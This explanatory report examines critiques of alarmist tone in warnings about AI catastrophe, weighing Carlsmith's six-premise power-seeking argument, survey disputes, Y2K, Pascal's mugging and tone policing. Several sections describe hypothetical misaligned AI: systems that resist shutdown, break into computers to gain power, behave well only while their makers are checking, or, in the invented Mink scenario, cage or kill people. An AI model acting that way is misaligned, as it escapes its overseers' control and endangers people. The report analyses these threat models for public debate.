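# Critiques of alarmist tone in public warnings about AI catastrophe

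## The warnings, their critics and the argument in dispute

Some researchers, company heads and campaigners warn in public that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Critics doubt that such machines will exist, or that they would behave as the warnings suppose, but much of the objection is to the way the warnings are made. Critics accuse the people who give them of claiming more certainty than they have and of repeating a kind of prophecy that has failed before. They also say that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does now, suits the companies that build AI, and frightens the public into despair or even violence. The common name for the fault is alarmism, which means raising more alarm than the evidence warrants.

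Objections to a warning's content are easy to confuse with objections to its tone. One person can believe the risk is real and still think a particular warning about it was irresponsible, while another can find the same warning sober but false. Separating the two kinds of objection requires defining a few terms and stating the argument without slogans.

### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Definitions vary, and critics attack the vagueness. An essay in the British magazine Prospect (2026) gives the usual definition, an ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as the average human, but objects that supporters drop empathy as soon as anyone asks about it. The essay argues that this leaves only whatever engineers can measure and companies can sell. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at most intellectual work.

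An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The second part covers futures in which everyone survives but people no longer decide anything important.

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The shorthand seems to have started in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum, and it appeared in newspapers in 2023. People who quote the same figure may mean different things by it. One may mean extinction within a century, and another any lasting loss of control. They may also differ on whether the figure assumes that somebody builds AGI.

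### The case for existential risk

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) wrote at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, breaks the worry down into six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world accurate enough to represent how gaining or losing power over people would affect those plans.

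1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, plans ahead, but its model of the world ends at the edge of the board. A system of the kind Carlsmith has in mind could plan a company's strategy for years ahead, and could work out what extra computing power, or a shutdown, would do to the plan.

2. There are strong incentives to build them. Carlsmith's comparison is with flammable tables. If buyers pay well for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables even though nobody wants a fire. In the same way a firm that only wants a job done may end up with a planning, strategically aware system because that is the cheapest way to do it.

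3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that people would still find attractive to deploy. A system is misaligned, in Carlsmith's usage, when it does something its designers did not intend because its objectives are wrong (and not because it is bad at the job). His example is the difference between an employee who steals from the company and one who gives a poor presentation. An employer notices the poor presenter quickly. A competent thief can look like an excellent hire.

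4. Some of the misaligned systems seek power in damaging ways. Suppose an AI system runs an electrical grid for two towns and, because of a flaw in its objectives, sends electricity to only one of them in certain storms. That is misaligned and harmful, but the harm has a limit. It turns into power-seeking if the system also breaks into other computers to improve its planning, or resists when engineers try to take it off the grid. Carlsmith sets the bar for this premise high, at something like a trillion dollars of damage across all such systems.

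5. The power-seeking scales up until practically all of humanity has lost power permanently. Engineers can isolate one rogue program at one utility. If similar systems run ports, payment networks and factories in most countries, and many of them go wrong together, the people who would have to switch them off may depend on them for food, money and communications.

6. That loss of power is an existential catastrophe. Chimpanzees are still alive, but what becomes of them depends on human decisions in which they have no part. People in the same position might even live comfortably, and humanity would still have lost its say over its own future.

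In this report, "the case for existential risk" means these six premises together. The step from the third to the fourth needs the most explaining, since it isn't obvious why a system with a slightly wrong objective would seek power. Carlsmith answers that power is useful for almost any objective, so a system that plans, and whose model of the world represents this fact, will by default have a reason to acquire power. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.

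OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, provided a small demonstration when it trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated room. It rewarded them only for staying hidden or for finding the other side, yet both teams learned to grab and lock down the movable blocks and ramps, because whoever controlled those tended to win. Carlsmith gives this limited weight because the room was simple and the trainers made no effort to discourage the behaviour, whereas a company building a commercial product presumably would.

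The psychologist Steven Pinker objected in 2018 that intelligence does not necessarily bring a desire for conquest, and offered women as a counterexample. Carlsmith replies that how much power people seek depends on how easily they can get it. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He grants that instrumental convergence is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false, since training might produce systems that never consider plans to gain power. He says this part of the argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. He also calls the comparison with chimpanzees, which he uses elsewhere in the report, "suggestive, but far from airtight", because chimpanzees are cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

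The case does without several things that its critics often attack. None of the premises mentions consciousness, malice or hatred of people. The first premise asks for superiority at some set of tasks that confer power, which Carlsmith deliberately makes a weaker condition than AGI. He frames the argument around the year 2070, so that many readers can expect to live to see it confirmed or refuted, but he says that the main arguments do not depend on a date. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the premises in simpler words and puts one condition more concretely, that some systems will be able to tell whether they are in training or in real use. (This matters for the third premise, because a system that can tell the difference might behave well only while its makers are checking.)

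Each of the six premises assumes the earlier ones, so a critic who refutes any one of them defeats the argument. Other routes to catastrophe, which Carlsmith sets aside, would remain possible. An objection to someone's tone does not refute any of the premises.

### Early warnings and early critics

The worry is much older than today's AI. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the problem clearly in 1960, and Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky also raised it. It reached a wide public in 2014 through *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom that Elon Musk and Bill Gates endorsed. Bostrom argues his case at length and with vivid images. He wrote that, faced with an "intelligence explosion", or runaway growth in machine intelligence, "we humans are like small children playing with a bomb". The news site BioEdge quoted the passage when it asked what AI experts thought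 of him.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a pressing problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He first made the comparison in Splinter's interview *The case against killer robots*, which Robohub (2015) also carried in February of that year. Ng thought the problem was so distant because human-level AI would need quite different methods. Translation software had by then processed more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet it still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of that text. In the nearer term, he worried about jobs.

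A year later, Fortune (2016) reported that Ng gave a shorter version at a conference in San Francisco, saying that worrying about killer robots is "like worrying about overpopulation on Mars". He added that he did not object to other people forming committees on the subject as long as he did not have to sit on one. Ng made the same comparison about "evil superintelligence" in a written answer in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*.

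Ng's remark depends almost entirely on the estimate of hundreds of years, which he offered as a guess. If the true figure were thirty years, the comparison with Mars would be much weaker, because research and regulation can easily take that long. The repeated talk of evil is also beside the point, because the case for existential risk depends on systems having the wrong objectives, not on their being evil.

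The joke relied on a claim about authority, that people worried about AI, such as Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking, did not build it, and that its builders did not share their concern. The blogger Scott Alexander tried to rebut this in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, which listed AI researchers on record as taking extreme risk or near-term superintelligence seriously. He included only professors with highly cited papers and industry scientists of similar standing. Alexander was responding to a list by the writer Ramez Naam, and warned that duelling lists misrepresented the controversy.

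Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, tried to replace the lists with data. In March 2016 the field's American professional association, AAAI, asked 193 of its fellows on his behalf when we will achieve superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results from the 80 who replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent answered "never". Etzioni published these figures in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a headline stating that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity.

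In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni's survey didn't ask about threats. Its only question was about AI timelines, which are estimates of when AGI or some other level of capability will arrive. Etzioni had treated 25 years as the limit of the foreseeable future and inferred that anyone who gave a later date saw no danger. Russell knew this was wrong in at least one case, because he had taken the survey and ticked "more than 25 years" himself. Bostrom had also written that his argument did not depend on a breakthrough being near. Dafoe and Russell said that, by Etzioni's reasoning, we should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change as well.

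Their own figures also need careful reading. They cited a survey by Bostrom of the hundred most-cited AI researchers, in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad". That total combines ordinary disappointment with existential catastrophe, so it is weaker evidence of concern about extinction than a quick reading suggests. They also recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Lord Rutherford dismissed energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake shows that an eminent scientist can be confident and wrong about what is far off, but it doesn't show that Ng and Etzioni were wrong too.

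In his November response, Etzioni apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed with his opponents that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. The two sides also disagreed less on substance than the headlines implied. Etzioni told Inverse, a science and technology website, that malevolent AI was a reasonable thing to think about over 50 or 100 years, but he denied that it was urgent.

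### The 2023 letter and statement, and what followed

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause voluntarily. Fortune (2023) pointed out that they had not explained how the pause would be verified. The institute's page eventually showed 31,810 signatures.

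Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a much shorter statement. In a single sentence, the signatories declared that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. They included the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei), as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive. Meta's leaders did not sign it. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept the text short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a brief statement might open up the discussion.

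The statement is so short that it contains no probability, date or account of how extinction would come about. People with very different views could therefore sign it, and a reader cannot tell from it which of Carlsmith's premises the signatories accept. The headline of the press release announcing it made a stronger claim, putting the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had agreed only that both deserve priority.

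Public interest in AI catastrophe faded after 2023, according to a podcast note for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). The note says that prominent scientists once toured the world with warnings and legislators drafted bills, but that people then moved on and used AI to plan their children's birthday parties. This is one programme's impression, unsupported by any count of headlines. The note is also imprecise about figures. It credits the pause letter to "30,000 experts", but these were signatures on a page that invited visitors to add their own. Some warnings also continued. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has argued for years that superintelligence would be lethal.

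The subject drew intense attention again in September 2026, after a young researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. The essayist in Prospect found it odd that claims at least a decade old had suddenly caused a political scramble, and was dismayed that so few journalists asked where the claims came from. The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* replied with a stunned "Wow" when Hinton said that one Anthropic researcher's estimate of the danger was "not unreasonable".

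People who warn of AI catastrophe have acquired the nickname "doomer", a usually disparaging word for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction. The word originated in discussions about oil. Barry Popik, who researches the origins of American words, found one use from 1979 and then regular use from February 2005 on a message board about peak oil, the point at which world oil production starts to fall. Doomers there expected oil depletion to cause a recession or a depression. The word later spread to people who thought climate breakdown was unavoidable, and to an internet cartoon of a young man who has given up.

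The word "doomer" fits the AI debate rather badly, because many of the earlier doomers were resigned to collapse and prepared for it, while the signatories of the 2023 letter were asking governments to prevent a catastrophe. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who has studied AI safety circles in San Francisco, says in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that he has never heard anyone there call themselves a doomer.

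### Who objects, and to which step

The critics have little in common beyond the people they criticise, and some disagree more sharply with one another than with Bostrom.

Researchers who study the harm AI already does to people are often called AI ethicists. Jesse McCrosky, a data scientist at Mozilla, asked AI models to judge people's trustworthiness from photographs of their faces, and found that racial bias often influenced the answers. He told TechTarget that talk of doom can make it easier to ignore such problems. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that rules written around a "future fantasy" will leave the existing technology ungoverned. The linguist Emily Bender objects that journalists treat industry insiders as the experts and everyone else as sceptics. These critics' main complaint is about priorities, and a person could share it while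 accepting all six premises, though many of the critics also doubt the first.

Technology optimists start from nearly the opposite position. The most extreme call themselves effective accelerationists, or e/accs, and want AI built as fast as possible. They generally agree that it will be extremely capable, so they accept part of Carlsmith's argument. Kaplan sums up their position on extinction as "Even if it does wipe out humanity, that is a good thing", since intelligence would go on advancing without us. Anyone who holds that view rejects the sixth premise but could in principle accept the other five. However, Kaplan is an outsider summarizing a movement fond of provocation, and most optimists make a milder point. Etzioni, for example, complained that gloomy predictions leave out the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent. Dafoe and Russell thought this was no argument at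 all, because cheap electricity is no reason to stop studying nuclear meltdowns.

Capability sceptics deny the first premise, or think it is so far from coming true that the other premises hardly matter. They include Ng and the quarter of Etzioni's respondents who answered "never". Such scepticism is soon outdated when it rests on the state of the technology. In TechTarget's feature, Kaplan and McCrosky both described the field as having reached a plateau, but later models have since advanced beyond it. The argument in Prospect is more durable because it challenges the concept of AGI. On this view, AGI is an arbitrary bundle of skills, and the real successes come from systems that do one thing very well, such as AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Even if that is right, it does not refute the first premise as Carlsmith words it, because a system could lack empathy, spatial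 sense and anything like a mind and still be better than any human at hacking and persuasion.

Some people who accept the risk, or at least take it seriously, also dislike the rhetoric. Some of them object to the term p(doom), which they find too ambiguous to be useful and off-putting to a general audience. Others dislike "doomer" because it turns a question of fact into a matter of group identity. Brian Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center, thinks that accelerationists spread the term for exactly that purpose, and that people worried about present and future harms waste time fighting each other when they could be working on the problems. Carlsmith shows some of the same caution. He attached rough probabilities to his premises, but wrote that he mainly hoped to set out the arguments in a way that people could debate productively, not to push for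 a specific number.

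## What makes a warning alarmist

The Oxford English Dictionary describes an alarmist as someone who tends to exaggerate potential dangers. *Democratic Alarmism*, a paper forthcoming in the political theory journal Constellations, sets out three ways a politician can exaggerate a danger. He can overstate how bad it is, for example by telling the public that a virus kills 5 per cent of the people it infects when he believes the figure is closer to 1 per cent. He can also claim that the danger is nearer or more likely than he thinks it is.

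The paper's examples are politicians who exaggerate on purpose, some to protect the public and some to gain power, and it treats deception as part of alarmism. That definition is too narrow for the dispute about AI, in which critics often accuse people of believing their own exaggerations. A broader definition of alarmism is raising more alarm than the evidence available at the time warrants, which includes sincere speakers but excludes people who have good evidence for raising a great deal of alarm.

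People also use "alarmist" when they only mean "alarming". In *Will AI Kill You?* (2026), the journalist Jesse Singal writes that advances in AI might kill everyone, and that "there's no non-alarmist way to say this". The claim is frightening, but he says only that this might happen, and he admits that he is "pretty worried" without knowing how likely it is.

### Five questions

A critic who calls a warning alarmist may be answering any of these questions:

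1. Is the claim true? Nothing about the speaker or the audience changes the answer.
2. Does the stated confidence match the evidence? "AI could kill everyone" needs much less support than "AI will kill everyone".
3. Is the language heated? People can shout a cautious estimate or murmur a wild one.
4. What effect does the warning have? It may lead to useful laws, to panic or to nothing at all.
5. Why does the speaker give it? The reason may be conviction, habit, or a book to sell. A critic who infers from the reason that the belief is unreliable is making a debunking argument, and a suspicious motive is not enough to make that argument work.

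Alarmism, as defined above, depends on whether the confidence expressed in a warning matches the evidence. A warning can be false, badly worded, harmful in its effects or badly motivated without being alarmist, though those faults matter for other purposes.

Suppose a hotel guest runs down a corridor screaming that the building is on fire, and it is. If she has seen flames, her warning is heated, true and fully justified. If she smelled burnt toast and guessed, her warning is still true, but she had no good reason to be so sure. Now suppose an engineer calmly tells a city council that its main bridge will fall within a year, and he has misread a sensor. He doesn't sound shrill, but he has raised far more alarm than his evidence warrants.

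A measured warning is harder to judge. If a forecaster gives a 2 per cent chance of disaster and none follows, the outcome is the one she said was likely, which critics often miss. A columnist in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, looked back at consultants who had given a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from a computer bug, and treated the percentage as a sophisticated cover for negative thinking. He may have been right about the consultants, but one quiet year is very little evidence about a 10 per cent estimate. Testing a forecaster takes a long series of forecasts, and even a perfect forecaster would raise many false alarms.

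### Acting on a small chance

People have to decide whether to act on a warning before they know how it will turn out. A simple rule for this is that a precaution is worth taking when

probability of the disaster × share of the risk removed × loss if it happens > cost of the precaution.

Suppose a disaster has a 2 per cent probability and would cause a loss of 200, and a precaution that costs 1 would halve the risk. The precaution saves 0.02 × 0.5 × 200 = 2 on average, so it is worth its price. But in 98 out of 100 such situations, nothing would have happened anyway. In one of the other two the precaution prevents the disaster, and in the other it fails. People who take the precaution therefore see no disaster 99 times out of 100, and in 98 of those 99 they spent the money for nothing. Anyone who judges by a single outcome will nearly always conclude that the warning was a mistake.

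The rule does not always justify a precaution. In this example the precaution breaks even at a probability of 1 per cent, so a sceptic who puts the chance at half a per cent should refuse to pay, because the expected saving is only 0.5. The argument then has to be about the probability, which "better safe than sorry" does not help to estimate.

### When the disaster doesn't come: the Y2K repairs

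The philosopher Hans Jonas thought it very unfair to mock people whose warnings had not come true. *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, in the Claremont Review of Books, quotes him as writing that "the prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming". *Les paradoxes de la prophétie de malheur* (Dupuy, 2020) quotes a fuller version, in which Jonas adds that the blunder of the people who raised the alarm may be their merit. The sociologist Anthony Giddens made a similar point about AIDS. Governments in rich countries ran frightening campaigns, the epidemic there stayed limited, and people then accused the governments of exaggerating.

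Jonas and Giddens explain why a good warning can look foolish later, but someone who gave a bad warning can use the same excuse. After a year without a disaster, people who gave warnings will say that the precautions worked, whether the danger was real or imagined. To tell which it was, we need to know what happened where nobody took the precautions. The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, provides some evidence of that kind.

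Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By 1998 governments and companies across the English-speaking world were checking millions of lines of code, and some households were storing water and tinned food. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts the cost of preparation at around US$300 billion. The Australian economist John Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, gives a worldwide figure of up to US$500 billion. When midnight reached New Zealand and Australia, the worst failure reported in the first hour was a bus ticket machine with the wrong date.

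Quiggin thinks that most of the money was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and the country worked only on critical systems. Eastern Europe did almost nothing. Neither had significant trouble. (Quiggin had been arguing in newspaper columns since 1998 that the threat was overblown, so he had his own record to defend.)

In defence of the repairs, the CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) pointed out that developing countries, Russia and Eastern Europe depended less on technology and were more used to coping when it broke. A press report reproduced in the Cult Education Institute's *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* adds that many countries had worked harder in the last few months than outsiders realised, with help from those that started early. Quiggin replies that computers were everywhere in Italy, and that countries with older machines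 and code should have suffered more. Quiggin also argues that if Italy could get by cheaply on other people's research, Australia could have done the same.

Quiggin's best evidence is the timing of the expected failures. Gartner, a consultancy that had done much to promote the worry, came to expect 35 per cent of them in 1999, when many organisations began their 2000 financial year, 10 per cent on 1 January 2000 and 55 per cent over the rest of that year. But no critical system was reported to have failed in 1999. If a third of the failures had done so little harm, the rest were unlikely to do much more. He argues that by the middle of 1999 most organisations could have stopped checking and simply repaired whatever broke. This is a good argument against the late spending but a weaker one against the early repairs, which may partly explain why 1999 was so quiet.

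The Y2K bug was real. Rankin wrote in the New Zealand column *Rankin On Thursday* that The Gambia had major problems on the night. In CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?*, a man who remembered the repairs guessed that about 70 per cent of the concern had been unfounded, but said that banks and hospitals had to check anyway. He also couldn't recall a Y2K problem that would have taken more than five minutes to fix, which lends some support to Quiggin.

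Nobody did a study that might have settled whether the Y2K warnings and spending were justified. Australia's programme cost an estimated A$12 billion, but the report accounting for it was 17 pages long and had no cost-benefit analysis. In *Y2K*, a later blog post, Quiggin says that there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on how bad the problem had been. On the available evidence, people who said that important systems needed checking were right, and people who were still predicting the end of the world as we know it in late 1999 were alarmist. The spending is harder to judge. Full repair has to be compared with the cheaper policy of protecting critical systems and fixing the rest when they failed, and on that comparison a good part of the money was probably spent for very little benefit.

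Quiggin also explains why so few people objected at the time. A manager who proposed to wait and fix things as they broke would get little credit if he was right, and blame or a lawsuit if something failed. A manager who paid to fix everything in advance was safe either way. Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024), in *Crying wolf*, found the opposite incentive. In ten studies with 5,342 participants, people were reluctant to warn about unlikely large-scale risks because they expected others to call them alarmist and blame them for the waste if nothing happened. The two findings are compatible because Y2K was already an official concern by 1998, so doubters were isolated, whereas for a new and improbable danger the person who raises it is isolated. Social pressure can therefore inflate or suppress warnings, depending on what the people around the speaker already believe.

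### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

The decision rule is open to dispute when the probability is tiny and the loss is enormous. Yudkowsky (2007) named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* and traced it to the way a few symbols can describe a huge number. In one notation, 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, and 3^^^3 is too long to write out. A stranger can therefore raise the stakes of a story much faster than the story becomes less plausible.

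In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned this into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers and offers a reward in return. Pascal puts his chance of getting it at 1 in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is now 100 happy days, against the one Pascal would give up. Pascal is committed to maximising expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

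In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour replaces the mugger's magic with existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a plague will soon kill everyone unless he buys the stranger a pint, because the brewery also makes vaccines and is £2 short on its electricity bill. The descendant gives the plague one chance in a billion and the rest of the story one in a million, or one in a quadrillion altogether. But if humanity survives for a billion years, about ten quadrillion people could still live, so the pint saves ten lives on average.

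The descendant objects that humanity will almost certainly die out later from some other cause. If he is 99 per cent sure of that, the pint is worth only a hundredth as much. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar argument using mathematical models. According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), he argues that the more pessimistic we are about existential risk, the less we should value reducing it. A future we rescue today is worth less if it is likely to end soon anyway. The size of the loss in the decision rule is therefore as open to dispute as the probability. The argument is also awkward for anyone who hopes to motivate people by describing one deadly threat after another.

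Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, look for a more general solution by adapting an old objection to Pascal's wager, that other gods might reward the opposite behaviour. For every mugger who wants the wallet, there could be another who would punish Pascal for giving it up. Balfour's mugger replies that there is no reason for such possibilities to cancel exactly, and any small difference between them will then decide everything. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, argue that abandoning expected value doesn't remove the problem. A theory must be either reckless, requiring us to give up a sure good for the tiniest chance of something vast enough, or timid, sometimes requiring us to turn down an enormous gain to avoid a slight extra risk.

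Jonas's own rule leaves out probability. Dinneen (2014) explains in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* that, because the stakes of modern technology are so high and our ability to predict is so poor, Jonas thought we should give prophecies of doom priority over prophecies of bliss and must never gamble with humanity's existence. This rule seems hard to follow literally. Balfour's mugger points out that even a drive to the supermarket could end in a collision with an envoy who was about to prevent a nuclear war. People therefore have to judge likelihood to some extent when deciding which prophecies deserve attention.

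Critics sometimes dismiss the case for existential risk as a Pascal's mugging. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a post on a discussion forum, objects to stretching the term to cover any argument with a low probability and high stakes. Few people who warn about AI have probabilities as small as a quadrillionth in mind. Vanderbilt University cites an estimate from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that puts existential risk from all causes this century at nearly 1 in 5, and people insure their houses against much smaller chances. That estimate may be far too high, but the mistake would then be overconfidence rather than a Pascal's mugging.

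The comparison with a mugging is fairer when a speaker who cannot defend a probability responds by claiming even higher stakes, or when the precaution removes only a tiny share of the risk. Even if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 5, a single donation might lower it by one part in a billion, and the donor then faces the same kind of choice as the person approached by the stranger in Balfour's pub example. A government that could halve the risk does not face that kind of choice.

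### Tone as evidence, and tone as an excuse

How certain a speaker sounds can help a listener judge a warning. Few of the researchers in Etzioni's 2016 survey expected superintelligence within 25 years. Someone who was certain then that it was close either knew something those researchers didn't or was overconfident, and overconfidence is far more common. A listener with nothing else to go on should trust such a speaker less, and the same goes for someone who is certain there is no danger. But certainty is only a clue to how well the speaker judges evidence, and it loses most of its value once the listener can examine the argument directly. The same reasoning doesn't apply to emotion, because a frightened person who says "I don't know, perhaps one in ten" has at least tried to give a calibrated answer.

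Other features of a speaker are even weaker evidence of whether a warning is right. Singal complains that people discount warnings about AI because many of the people giving them come from an odd subculture in Berkeley, while the best-known optimists are media-trained executives. He mentions the leather jacket worn by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Neither the subculture's oddness nor Huang's jacket affects whether any of Carlsmith's premises is true.

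Philosophers who study anger use the term "tone policing" for objecting to how someone speaks as a way to avoid dealing with what they say. According to *Tone policing and the assertion of authority* (Blog of the APA, 2022), a person who does this claims three kinds of authority: to set the rules of the conversation, to decide what counts as knowledge, and to judge which emotions are acceptable. The post calls the move "a redirection and a refusal". Bailey (2018) describes it as one of the practices that silence people who complain of injustice. Lepoutre argues in *Rage Inside the Machine* that angry speech can draw listeners' attention to morally important features of a situation that they would otherwise miss. Howes and Hundleby argue that anger has more value in argument than people usually recognise.

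Their argument applies only partly to AI. They are writing about anger, and Bailey in particular has marginalised speakers in mind, whereas the company heads who signed the 2023 extinction statement have no trouble getting a hearing. The logical point still holds, because a critic who replies "you sound hysterical" to "these systems may resist being switched off" has not answered the claim about the systems. One practical way to test an objection is to rewrite the warning in the dullest possible words and see whether the objection still applies. "You gave no reason for the 90 per cent" still would. "You're frightening people" may too, but as an objection to the warning's effect.

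Alarmed people can also police tone. In an essay on climate politics quoted on the blog ayjay, Taylor Dotson argues that activists made personal alarm a test of whether someone understood the problem, and used the label "denialist" to discredit people who doubted the worst scenarios. Such a group dismisses calm people even when their objections are good, just as sceptics dismiss frightened people.

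A calm tone can also mislead, because it can make a grave claim sound unimportant. *Democratic Alarmism* reports the philosopher Robert Goodin's argument that people who hear about a health risk in neutral scientific language may be able to repeat the figures without grasping how serious the risk is, and that they need to feel some fear to understand it. Climate science may be another example. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, cites the climate scientist James Hansen's suggestion that cautious predictions seem more authoritative, and argues that this caution left the public and policymakers badly informed about the worst risks.

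In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares argues that people who seem embarrassed by their warning teach listeners to dismiss it. His main example is SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Politicians attacked it as ordinary business regulation, which doesn't surprise Soares, because he thinks people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for an annual report. One of the bill's drafters concluded instead that a milder version might have passed, and Soares concedes that the episode didn't show which of them was right. He adds in a footnote that he wants people to be bolder in what they say rather than in how they say it, and that a speaker who seems arrogant or overconfident can cause a backlash.

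The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum would sometimes allow exaggeration. Sunstein's reason is that accurate figures often produce the wrong amount of fear, since people overreact to horrific dangers that are very unlikely and neglect likely ones that are far off. Nussbaum gives the example of a politician who calls a hurricane a "monster storm" to get people to evacuate. If the phrase raises a complacent town's worry to a sensible level, it is odd to say that it caused more alarm than the evidence warranted.

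A speaker who exaggerates to correct an audience's complacency has to guess how complacent it is, and a national audience includes people who are already terrified. People who later discover the exaggeration may also stop trusting the next warning. *Democratic Alarmism* raises this as one of its objections to political deception in general. It is safer to hold speakers to what they claim. They can still show fear and describe what the disaster would be like, as long as they give the same probability they would give in a seminar.

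## Certainty, probabilities and vivid scenarios

In 2023, Steven Pinker accused people who fear AI of overconfidence. He wrote that they start from a couple of assumptions and then reason abstractly, "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes the passage with approval. *Red-teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also criticizes "compounding assumptions and intuitive leaps", citing an article by Yudkowsky in Time magazine as its example. Yudkowsky wrote there that if somebody builds a superhumanly smart AI under anything like today's conditions, the death of everyone on Earth is "the obvious thing that would happen".

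Critics also object to precise probabilities for something nobody can measure, and to detailed stories that make a catastrophe feel more likely than it is. If these objections are right, the people giving the warnings should be less certain, but the objections don't show how large the remaining risk is.

### The near-certain version

Few people state the case for existential risk with more certainty than Yudkowsky and Soares do in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Singal says became a bestseller. Yudkowsky had already taken a similar tone on 1 April 2022. According to Kraus's *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), he announced that day, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", saying humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem. In his review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander found MIRI cagey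 about its own probability of extinction, but guessed that it was around 95 to 99 per cent. He put his own below 25 per cent.

The title makes a conditional claim, about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares can therefore take Carlsmith's first premise as given, and they spend most of their effort on the third, the difficulty of building aligned systems. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

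1. Engineers grow an AI instead of designing it. They adjust billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and they can't write a goal directly into the result.
2. Training towards a target doesn't produce a mind that wants the target. Evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, and the result was a species that uses contraception and founds monasteries.
3. A superintelligence with strange goals would have no reason to keep people around. Flourishing humans would be the best means to its ends only by coincidence, much as a builder with no interest in arithmetic might happen to use a prime number of stones.
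4. Engineers can't learn by trial and error, because the first serious failure kills everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the second step with Mink, an invented chatbot trained to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat all day. With one complication, it prefers artificial conversation partners, so it kills the humans. With another, it prefers nonsense strings that trigger its sense of a good chat more strongly than any conversation could, as opioids do with human pleasure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect many complications at once, so they think nobody could predict what a real system would want. They conclude that governments should ban further AI progress by treaty and inspect anyone who owns more than a handful of the most powerful chips.

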